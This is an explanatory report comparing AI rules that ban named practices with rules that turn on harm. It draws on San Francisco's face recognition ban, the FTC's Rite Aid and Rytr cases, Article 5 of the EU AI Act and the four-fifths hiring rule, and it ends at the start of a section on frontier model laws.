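# Banning AI practices by name or testing for harm: how the two kinds of rule compare

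## The two kinds of rule and the words used to compare them

Governments that set limits on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use two kinds of rule. A category ban forbids a named practice or tool, whether or not it does harm in a particular case. A harm-based test imposes duties or penalties only when someone shows harm or a specified likelihood of harm. American authorities have tried both on face recognition software, which identifies people by comparing their faces with stored images.

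In 2019 San Francisco banned all city departments, including the police, from obtaining or using face recognition. This was the first such ban in the country, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019), a law firm's briefing. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a department breaches the ban by using the software, even if every match is correct and no one is harmed.

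The ban does not cover private businesses, so other laws govern shops in the same city. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that face recognition in hundreds of Rite Aid stores produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on them followed shoppers, searched them and accused them of shoplifting. The face recognition charges were based on those injuries and on the precautions that the company had skipped. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year bar on using the technology for surveillance. A harm-based case therefore ended in something close to a category ban, but only for one company.

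### Trigger, burden and fit

A rule's trigger is the fact that someone must establish before the rule applies. In San Francisco the trigger is that a department obtained, kept, accessed or used face recognition. A dispute would be about whether a product fits the city's definition, which includes any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person by their face. In the Rite Aid case the trigger was harm that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, which takes much more to establish. The FTC's complaint covered what employees did to customers, whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy before installing it, and whether anyone counted the false matches. The side that must prove its case, and loses if it cannot, carries the burden of proof. The trigger largely determines how heavy that burden is.

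A ban requires less proof than a harm test but may match the harm less closely. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it misses harmful conduct. San Francisco's face recognition ban is arguably both, since it would stop the police from running a kidnapped child's photograph through a database but doesn't apply to the city's shops. Lawmakers usually deal with over-inclusion by writing exceptions, which are uses that the text of a ban permits. San Francisco's exceptions cover results that a department receives by accident and devices with built-in face recognition that nobody uses.

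A category ban still rests on a view about harm, but the legislature forms that view once, for a whole class of conduct, and nobody reopens it in individual cases. If the view is mistaken, the mistake affects every application of the ban. The bans in the European Union's AI Act, for instance, cover practices that "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights", according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the law professors Kaminski and Selbst see two merits in this approach. Companies get a clear line with little room for interpretation, and public lawmakers draw that line rather than agencies, courts or private standards bodies. They are less impressed by the EU's list itself, which they think mostly responds to news stories about misused algorithms. They nickname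 one item the "Minority Report ban" and another the "Clearview AI ban".

### Harm, risk and proxies

Arguments about harm-based rules often switch between harm and risk without distinguishing them. Harm is an injury that has happened, such as a search of an innocent customer in front of her family, while risk is a forecast of harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but the Act contains no formula for combining them.

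How a regulator combines probability and severity can change which system it worries about most. Suppose one system has a 1-in-10 chance of doing harm of severity 1 to a given person, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing harm of severity 100. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.1 for both, so a regulator who multiplies would treat them alike. A regulator who ranks by severity first would worry far more about the second. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the Act implies a severity-first approach, but notes that the Commission has published no method for the calculation. A more serious problem is that the numbers in this example are invented, and real severity scores would be hard to assign for some harms. We can imagine a severity scale for broken bones, but it is much harder to see what a score of 40 for lost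 privacy would mean. Kaminski and Selbst make a similar point, that measuring and predicting works well for physical safety and badly for human rights.

Harm and risk are hard to measure, so lawmakers sometimes use a proxy instead, which is an easily measured quantity such as accuracy or computing power. A threshold is the number or level at which a rule starts to apply. A well-known AI rule that uses both covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, including ones their makers did not intend. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A model with those capabilities counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce the risks.

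The threshold uses computing power as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, which is itself a forecast of harm. Such a rule fits neither of the two kinds, because a model above the threshold can stay on the market, and the threshold applies without any evidence that the model has hurt someone or is likely to. A threshold that measures capability directly with test scores fits neither kind for the same reasons. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by demonstrating, from the model's capabilities, that it presents none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the provider and treats lack of systemic risk as a defence. The Commission must also amend the number when technical progress makes it out of date, so the legislators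 evidently did not expect 10^25 to identify the same sort of model for long.

### What triggers a rule, and when it applies

A rule's trigger and its timing are separate choices. A before-the-fact rule applies before anyone uses a system, and an after-the-fact rule applies once something has gone wrong. Either can have a named practice or harm as its trigger. San Francisco's ban worked in advance and the harm test in the Rite Aid case worked afterwards, but bans and harm tests don't have to divide that way.

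| | Before the fact | After the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Named practice** | The EU forbids systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet | A San Francisco department that receives face recognition results by accident must log them |
| **Harm** | The EU forbids an AI toy that is likely to lead children into serious injury | The FTC acts against Rite Aid over its treatment of shoppers |

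The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, gives the example of a toy that talks to children and encourages them to take on risky challenges. The Act's ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities covers the toy only if significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely. A company can therefore break this rule before any child is hurt, but someone has to predict the harm and defend that prediction. Gasiola and colleagues use the same provision to show that even the Act's bans can leave the company to make a concrete assessment of risk.

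The logging duty, by contrast, applies whether or not anyone is worse off. A department that receives face recognition information it did not ask for, perhaps from another police force, commits no violation as long as it records the event in its annual surveillance report. A drafter might want a rule like this because it produces a public record without a dispute over whether anyone was injured.

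Keeping the two choices apart also shows why a common objection to harm-based tests is too broad. A legislature can require a forecast of harm before a product goes on sale, so the complaint that "by the time the regulator acts, people have already been hurt" is fair only against after-the-fact rules.

### The EU AI Act and the American patchwork

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI into four tiers. The top tier bans nine practices by the European Commission's count, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are lawful if they meet requirements on matters like data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those requirements apply from December 2027, or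 from August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. The transparency tier covers chatbots and AI-generated content, and mainly requires that people know what they are dealing with. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, is minimal risk and carries no new duties. Most obligations fall on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and the rest mainly on deployers, who use it in their work.

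Kaminski and Selbst compare the tiers to a traffic light, with red for the bans, yellow for high-risk systems and green for the rest. The comparison is useful, but the Act mixes category bans and harm-based tests within both red and yellow. The law puts a system in the high-risk tier if its use appears on a list, which is a named-practice trigger. But the provider of a listed system can take it out of the tier by determining that it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that decision and register the system, but no authority checks the decision beforehand. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the nudification ban covers both systems whose purpose is to make nudified images and systems that reach the market without reasonable safety measures against making them. To apply the second part, an authority has to decide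 what precautions were reasonable, much as the FTC did with Rite Aid.

The same technology can fall into two tiers. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people at a distance by comparing their face, gait or voice with a database. It bans police from doing this live in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding victims or stopping an imminent threat to life. If police do it later, from recorded footage, the Act treats the system as high-risk instead of banning it.

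The United States has no general federal AI law. In their 2025 guide, Kaminski and Selbst found American bans and pauses on AI uses only in cities and states, and little other regulation with much force when the EU passed its Act. The rules therefore vary by place. Portland prohibits private entities from using face recognition in places of public accommodation, roughly businesses open to the public, which San Francisco's ban does not cover. Portland would not have to prove any false matches to act against a pharmacy that used cameras like Rite Aid's. Federal agencies rely on older, general laws, as the FTC did with consumer protection law. A general AI statute from Congress would raise the question of preemption, meaning whether federal law overrides state and local law, and bans like these could disappear.

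### Durability, gaming and political price

Anyone choosing between the two kinds of rule, or combining them, needs to know how long the rule will stay effective, how people will evade it, and what its supporters will have to concede to pass it.

Durability is how well a rule holds up as AI improves. On the day of the San Francisco vote, Brian Hofer, who chaired the Privacy Advisory Commission in neighbouring Oakland, told Fortune (2019) that his biggest worry was that face recognition would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". A rule triggered by false matches would apply less often as the software improved, even as the power to follow people around a city grew. San Francisco's ban applies whatever the error rate, but its definition would not cover a new way of tracking people that doesn't use faces. Durability also depends on how easily lawmakers can repair a rule. The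 EU can change its list of bans only by passing new legislation, but the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list on its own authority if the use falls in one of the eight areas already covered and poses at least as much risk as uses already on the list.

Gaming a rule means keeping to its wording or measurement while defeating its purpose. The Act separates live from later face recognition, and its definition of "real-time" includes limited short delays to prevent agencies from avoiding the ban by adding one. Harm-based tests can also be gamed. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that calculate their own risk choose the method that puts their system in a lower tier.

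A rule's political concessions are the exceptions and delays its supporters accepted, and the other rules they gave up, to get it passed. The EU's ban on live face recognition by police was among the most contested parts of the AI Act, and it passed with exceptions. The 2026 amending law that added the nudification ban also delayed the main high-risk duties by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027. This does not prove that anyone traded one for the other, but a campaigner who counts only the new ban as the outcome leaves out the delay.

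## How to write a ban on a named practice

Article 5 of the AI Act is a good model for drafting a category ban because it began with eight, which the legislators did not all write the same way, and the 2026 ban on nudification apps makes a ninth. The first eight have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days later, give examples of what falls inside and outside each of the eight. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the bans mean.

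A drafter has to decide what to call the practice, how to define the words, which uses to permit, whom to bind and how heavily to punish a breach. The choice of name has the largest effect on how broad the ban is.

### Naming the practice

A drafter can name a practice by its technique, purpose or setting, or by the actor who carries it out, and most of the bans in Article 5 combine several of these. The scraping ban names a technique (untargeted scraping by an AI system) and a purpose (building a face recognition database). The emotion recognition ban names a function and two settings, workplaces and educational institutions. The ban on live face recognition names the technique, actor, setting and timing.

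The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that none of the Act's eight bans forbids a technology outright. San Francisco, by contrast, stopped its departments from having face recognition at all. The European approach bans fewer harmless uses, but an inspector often cannot tell whether software is lawful without finding out who uses it, where and for what.

The conditions in each ban are cumulative, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, so a system breaches Article 5 only if it meets every condition of at least one ban. Each condition that a drafter adds can therefore only shrink a ban or leave it the same size. The European Commission splits the scraping ban into four conditions: someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system, to create or expand a face recognition database, by untargeted scraping, with images from the internet or CCTV. Almost every word lets something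 out:

- "Facial" leaves out voice samples.
- "AI systems" leaves out scraping without AI.
- "Facial recognition databases" leaves out a collection of faces that a company uses only to train an image generator.
- "Untargeted" leaves out a search of the web for one suspect or for a group of trafficking victims.
- "Create or expand" leaves out a database that someone finished before February 2025 and has not added to with AI since, although data protection law still covers it.

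The manipulation ban covers systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Because of the "or", an authority that cannot prove what a company intended can try to prove what its product did.

The legislators judged the risk in advance, which *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a book chapter on Article 5, calls a top-down approach. Someone still has to check whether a ban's conditions are met, and the Commission expects this to be done case by case for every ban. The check is much harder when one of the conditions is harm.

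### Which of the eight bans require harm

The bans in Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, differ in what an authority would have to show about harm.

| Ban | Harm an authority must show | Exceptions in the ban itself |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and deception | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | None |
| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | None |
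| Social scoring | Unfavourable treatment that is out of context, unjustified or disproportionate | None |
| Predicting that a person will offend, solely from profiling or personality | None | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | None | None |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | None | Medical or safety reasons |
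| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits | None | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| Live remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places | None | Searches for certain victims and missing people; serious threats to life or of terrorism; finding suspects of listed crimes |

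The first two bans on the list are harm-based tests. To prove manipulation, an authority must show that a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique was used, that it appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that the person decided differently as a result, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to. The legislators eased this a little in the recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Under recital 29, in the version published by the Council of the European Union, significant harm includes important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. The harm can build up over time and the company need not have intended it, but the authority must still link it to the system.

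That link can cause problems even where the harm is obvious. When the European Commission reviewed the list in 2026, it concluded that the first two bans might cover AI tools for scams, depending on whether the victim's loss is significant and whether there is a plausible causal link to the AI system, such as a deepfake of a relative asking for money. It found that neither ban covered nudification apps, because the apps do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. A harm-based ban can therefore miss an abuse that nobody foresaw, even a severely harmful one, if the abuse does not meet the ban's other conditions.

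The ban on social scoring falls between the two kinds of rule. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment, and that treatment either occurs in a setting unrelated to where the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. An authority does not have to show an injury. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the probability of benefit fraud from data such as ethnic origin or skin colour. A claimant singled out for checks could presumably complain without having lost any money. Ordinary credit scoring is usually outside the ban and classed as high-risk instead.

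The other five need no proof of harm, but some are stricter than others. The crime prediction ban depends heavily on the word "solely". The legislators based it on the presumption of innocence (recital 42), under which people should be judged on what they have done, not on their nationality, number of children, level of debt or type of car. If police use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime, the ban does not apply and the system is classed as high-risk instead. The ban also does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences.

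The exceptions to the ban on live identification include a harm test. Before using the technology, police must consider how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be if they did not use it, and how using it would affect everyone's rights. They normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, who must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate. The burden of proof is therefore on the police, which is sensible because they hold the evidence about the threat.

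### Definitions and exceptions

The Act does not define some of the most important words in Article 5. One is "use", which the European Commission reads broadly enough to include misuse that the maker could not have foreseen. The Act's definition of "biometric data" is wider than the one in EU data protection law because the data need not be capable of identifying anyone. It can include the way a person walks or types, as well as heartbeats and brain signals. A ban that uses this definition covers more than a reader who thinks of fingerprints and faces would expect.

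Exceptions can also come from outside the ban. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency may run live face recognition that the police may not. It also excludes research and development before a product reaches the market, and it places no duties on private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission's example is a city that wants to test face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. Free and open-source software is excluded from most of the Act but not from Article 5.

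A short exception can be much wider than its authors would like. The one for emotion recognition covers systems intended for "medical or safety reasons", and Article 5 adds no further limits. The Commission supplies them in its guidelines:

- Therapeutic uses means uses of medical devices that carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.
- Safety means protecting life and health, and does not extend to preventing theft or fraud.
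- The employer must have an explicit need, keep the use strictly necessary and proportionate, and consider less intrusive alternatives.

These limits are reasonable, but an employer fighting a fine would have good reason to challenge them, and a court could decide that the law's wording does not support all of them. A drafter who wants a narrow exception should write the limits into the ban.

A use that escapes a ban is rarely unregulated. Most systems that fall under an exception to Article 5 count as high-risk, and data protection, employment and discrimination law still apply. Member states may also keep or pass laws that protect workers better, including laws that remove the medical exception for emotion recognition at work.

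### Who is bound and what a breach costs

Seven of the eight bans in Article 5 cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so they bind providers and deployers. The ban on live identification covers only use, so Article 5 does not stop a company from selling police a system they are rarely allowed to use, although the rules for high-risk systems still apply to it.

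When a ban binds both providers and deployers, it must be clear what a provider has to do about its customers. The European Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to behave, or to be directly used, in a prohibited way. They should build in safeguards where feasible and forbid banned uses in their terms. This works fairly well for a manipulative chatbot, whose maker controls how it behaves, but less well when the ban names a setting, such as the workplace. The maker of a general emotion recognition tool may not know whether a customer will use it on patients or on warehouse staff, so the maker can do little more than prohibit the second use, explain the rule and act if it learns of a breach. In practice, a ban that names a setting relies on deployers to comply, and there are many more deployers than providers to monitor.

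When an employee operates a system under a company's control, the company is the deployer, not the employee, and it is liable even if the supplier's terms forbade what it did. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets separate conditions for providers and deployers in its nudification ban, which is clearer than leaving the division of responsibilities to guidelines.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. The Act also lets member states use warnings and other non-monetary measures, and it requires penalties to take account of the interests and economic viability of small businesses, according to *CHAPTER XII*,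 the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the penalty provisions.

The threat of a fine may be much weaker for public bodies. Each member state decides whether, and to what extent, to fine its own authorities. The ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement, so police in a country that exempts public authorities from fines could breach it without being fined. EU institutions face a maximum fine of €1.5 million. Campaigners who are mainly worried about government use of AI should check the penalty clause as well as the ban.

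### A worked example: emotion recognition at work

The emotion recognition ban was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The legislators gave two main reasons in recital 44 for adding it. One is that the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person expresses them differently at different times. The other is that workers and students are in a weak position to object.

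A call centre breaches the ban if it uses software to infer anger from its staff's voices. The European Commission gives almost exactly this example. An authority would have to show that the software infers emotions from voices and that the company uses it on people at work. It would not have to show that the readings were wrong or that anyone lost a bonus because of them. The ban also covers job applicants and staff on probation.

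The Commission allows a call centre to use the software for an employee's personal training, provided that the results do not reach human resources and cannot affect assessment or promotion. Training is neither a medical nor a safety reason, so the Commission seems to have added an exception to the law by interpretation. The exception may be harmless if companies respect the conditions, but a worker would have trouble checking that they do, and a cautious employer would not assume that a court would accept it.

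**The same tool on customers.** The Commission says that the call centre may use the software to detect angry or impatient callers, for example to help staff cope with them. The system is then high-risk, and the company must tell callers about it. Allowing this use fits the argument about power better than the argument about science, since software that misreads an employee's voice will presumably misread a caller's as well. It also fits the wording badly. Article 5 forbids inferring the emotions of "a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions", and the Commission's own definition of a workplace includes shops, stadiums and museums, so the ban, read literally, covers shoppers. The Commission nevertheless says that a supermarket may use cameras to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, if it ensures that employees are not tracked and has sufficient safeguards.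 A call centre would presumably have to keep its staff's voices out of the analysis.

**Written messages.** Suppose the company analyses its staff's chat messages for signs of frustration. The wording of the ban seems to cover this, since the software infers emotion. Elsewhere the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, but the ban does not use that term. The Commission still interprets the ban as limited to biometric data, for consistency with the rest of the Act, and recital 44 supports that reading. On this view the company may analyse what employees write but not the rhythm of their keystrokes, which is biometric data. Of the four results, this is probably the most open to challenge, because it depends on a condition that is not in the ban itself.

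A haulage company may use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep. Fatigue detection is outside the ban, so it doesn't need the safety exception. In recital 18, the legislators excluded physical states such as pain and fatigue from the notion of emotion recognition, and gave systems that detect tired pilots and drivers as an example. The guidelines follow the recital.

A company that relies on the safety exception must meet the Commission's conditions on necessity and proportionality, and may not use the data for anything else. Article 5 puts no such conditions on a company that detects fatigue, though data protection law may. The Commission treats measuring an employee's boredom as emotion recognition and forbids it, unless a lack of concentration would be specifically dangerous, as with hazardous machinery or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the results to judge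 performance. Monitoring general stress levels or trying to detect burnout is also forbidden. An employer may therefore look for tiredness but not for burnout, and the engineers who build these systems may find it hard to separate the two.

A drafter who wanted the Commission's results without the uncertainty could write most of them into the ban. The ban might forbid using AI to infer the emotions or intentions of a worker, job applicant, pupil or student from biometric data, and state that fatigue and pain are not emotions. The list of people would exclude the shopper, and "from biometric data" would exclude the chat messages. A drafter who also wanted to protect staff from analysis of their messages could leave out that phrase.

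Limiting the ban to certain settings also leaves out people who are no more able to object than employees are. In the European Commission's 2025 consultation, several respondents asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration, where the person being assessed may be seeking asylum. The Commission saw no immediate need for one because it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. Those rules had not yet started to apply, so probably no one could have supplied that evidence.

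### Enforcement so far

In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced enforcement or other regulatory action under Article 5. The Forum dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's May 2026 report dates it to 2 August 2026.

In the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, the chapter on penalties applies twelve months after entry into force, in August 2025. The chapter on the authorities' market surveillance powers has no early start date, so it applies after the general period of twenty-four months. Companies therefore had to obey the bans for the first eighteen months while the system for enforcing them was incomplete. Many countries also missed the August 2025 deadline to designate their authorities, and the Commission reported in May 2026 that designation was still under way.

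As of December 2026, the full powers have been in force for four months. The review and the Commission's report both predate them, so the claim that nobody has enforced Article 5 is well supported only up to that summer. Article 99, as reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, requires member states to report their fines to the Commission every year. Those reports should show any fines that authorities did not publicise.

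Responsibility is also split among several regulators. Under a bill that Ireland published in February 2026, the Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion recognition at work, the central bank would handle prohibited practices in the financial services it regulates, and the media and data protection regulators would handle other parts. The call centre's staff would complain to one body and its customers possibly to another. Since the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so it would usually handle a case about a manipulative chatbot from a large AI developer.

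The lack of cases does not show that companies are obeying the bans. For its 2026 review, the European Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents recorded in an OECD database between January 2024 and May 2025. It picked out about 30% for closer study, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly 760, either fell under Article 5 or were close enough to need checking. Some, including cases of emotion recognition at work, appeared to be covered by the existing bans. These incidents do not amount to 760 breaches, because the database draws mostly on media reports from around the world and the bans did not yet apply for most of the period.

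The Future of Privacy Forum notes that data protection authorities have already used the EU's general data protection law against practices that Article 5 now bans. In recital 39, the legislators also mention national decisions that prohibited remote biometric identification outside law enforcement. A company that scrapes faces may therefore still hear first from a data protection authority, which can act under the older law without having to show that the scraping was untargeted or used AI.

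## How to write a rule that turns on harm

Two of the eight original bans in Article 5 apply only if an authority can show significant harm, and they are the hardest to prove. A rule based entirely on harm has that difficulty in every case, so it matters a great deal which injuries it covers, how much injury is enough and who has to prove it.

### Which harms count

Physical injury and damage to property are the easiest harms to write into a rule, because courts and insurers have long experience assessing them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, stays fairly close to these harms. It now counts software as a product, and it lets people claim compensation if a defective product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of non-professional data. Someone refused a loan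 by a biased system has no claim under the directive and would have to rely on discrimination law.

Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticised this narrowness while the directive was still under negotiation, objecting that it would not cover bias, financial losses from faulty AI products or harm to society. She made the same objection to a companion directive on AI liability, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025.

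The list is narrow partly for practical reasons, though. To compensate the loan applicant, a court would have to decide whether a fair system would have approved her and what the loan was worth to her. Putting a money value on lost privacy is no easier than scoring it. Harm to society, such as voters no longer believing genuine video, has no single victim who could bring a claim, so a public body would have to enforce any rule that covers it.

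A drafter can also use a general word instead of a list. Congress did this in 1914, when it prohibited "unfair methods of competition" and left the newly created FTC to work out what that meant. A committee report said that defining every unfair practice would be "an endless task". Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938, and the FTC now enforces that ban in cases involving AI.

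### The unfairness test and Rite Aid

For decades the FTC's test for unfairness was loose. By 1964 it took account of injury to consumers, breaches of public policy and unethical conduct. In a 1980 policy statement the FTC made injury the main criterion and undertook not to act on unethical conduct alone. Congress put the statement's conditions into the statute in 1994. A practice is now unfair only if:

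- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In the 1980 statement, a "substantial" harm is usually a loss of money or a risk to health or safety. Emotional distress is not ordinarily enough. A small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm.

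The Rite Aid case shows what it takes to meet these conditions. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that staff acting on false matches had stopped customers from buying medicines and called the police. Staff at one store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother then missed work because the child was so upset. The complaint also includes humiliation, but alongside these more tangible injuries.

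The causal link was harder to establish, because store employees, not the software, dealt with shoppers, and they kept poor records. They logged no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The FTC therefore inferred many of the errors from where the alerts occurred. A photograph that staff uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020 produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Another image produced more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. The FTC could make this argument only because somebody had kept the alerts. A drafter who chooses a harm test should probably add a duty to keep records that applies before anyone complains.

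The facts helped the FTC on the second condition. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the cameras and instructed employees not to reveal them, so shoppers had no reason to go elsewhere. If the company had put up a sign, it could have argued that shoppers had a choice, though that argument would be weak for someone who needed a prescription that evening.

The complaint covers the third condition in one sentence, which asserts that the benefits did not outweigh the harms. It contains no estimate of how much theft the cameras prevented. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the face recognition allegations, according to ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*, but it settled, so no judge weighed the two sides.

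The cameras were meant to capture every customer who came in, but the face recognition charge covers only the harm from false matches. A shopper whom the system scanned and correctly ignored is not a victim under the charge. Someone who thinks the scanning itself is a harm would want a ban, or a harm test that lists loss of privacy.

The settlement went further than the charge. Besides the five-year ban, the FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid would also have to put safeguards on any later system and stop using it if the company could not control the risks. The terms the FTC announced included no payment to shoppers.

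The ban did not matter for long. Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*), less than two years after the FTC announced the ban. The case was also slow. Rite Aid used the technology from 2012 to 2020 and, by the FTC's account, stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. The FTC filed its complaint more than three years later. Other pharmacy chains could treat the case as a warning, but they were free to install the same cameras and argue that their precautions were better.

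### When the harm is only likely

The unfairness test covers harm that is "likely", so in principle the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. A case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, shows how much people can disagree about what "likely" means.

In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool could generate detailed customer reviews without regard for their accuracy. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews. A year later, a commission with a new majority set the order aside. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, so it had not shown that substantial injury was likely. The commission also said the earlier majority had dismissed the tool's legitimate uses without evidence, and it quoted its chairman's objection to outlawing a tool "merely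 because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

The second commission had a point, since almost any writing tool can produce a false review. But according to the complaint, some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, and it is hard to think of many honest reasons to do that. If a legislature believes such evidence should be enough, it can write the inference into the rule, for instance by presuming that harm is likely when a service produces more than a set number of reviews for one user. Otherwise the answer may change with the commissioners, as it did here, although the White House had also asked the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation.

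### The four-fifths rule

Discrimination in hiring has a more precise test, although it may not last much longer. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the "four-fifths rule". An employer calculates the rate at which it selects applicants from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. The agencies generally treat a result below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

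Suppose software for sorting job applications accepts 60% of men and 48% of women. The ratio is 48 ÷ 60 = 0.80, which passes. If it accepts 45% of women, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, which raises suspicion.

An adverse-impact ratio below 0.80 is only grounds for suspicion. The National Law Review describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method, not a theory of discrimination. In this report's terms, the ratio is a proxy and 0.80 is a threshold. The legal test comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress amended in 1991. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the claimant can still win by identifying a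 less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

This division of the burden of proof suits AI rather well. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated screens can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. If the applicant had to explain the software, the claim would fail. Under Title VII, once the applicant has shown the disparity, the employer's failure to understand the software hurts the employer's case instead.

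The ratio itself is crude, as some invented results show.

| Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | Result | What the ratio misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 of 10,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 0.80 | Passes | Luck could not plausibly explain a gap of 1,200 people |
| 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.75 | Suspect | Luck alone would produce a gap this big about two times in five |
| 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0.92 | Passes | The software rejects women five times as often as men |
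| 7 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.70 | Suspect | The gap is three people in a thousand |

The guidelines allow for some of this. The agencies can treat a smaller difference as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and can disregard a larger one based on numbers too small to be reliable. Under a rule that borrowed the 0.80 threshold without these qualifications, the first employer in the table would pass and the second would fail. An employer may also be able to alter the ratio by changing who counts as an applicant.

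The federal government is now abandoning the guidelines. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EEOC, in its regulatory agenda, projected issuing a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027.

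Title VII would remain. An opinion from the Justice Department does not bind the courts, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. Employers would lose the agreed threshold of 0.80. The agencies can remove it without a vote in Congress because it was in agency guidelines. A threshold in a statute would be safer from a change of government, but mistakes in it would be harder to correct.

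### Catastrophic harm in California and New York

Two state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, use much higher numbers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

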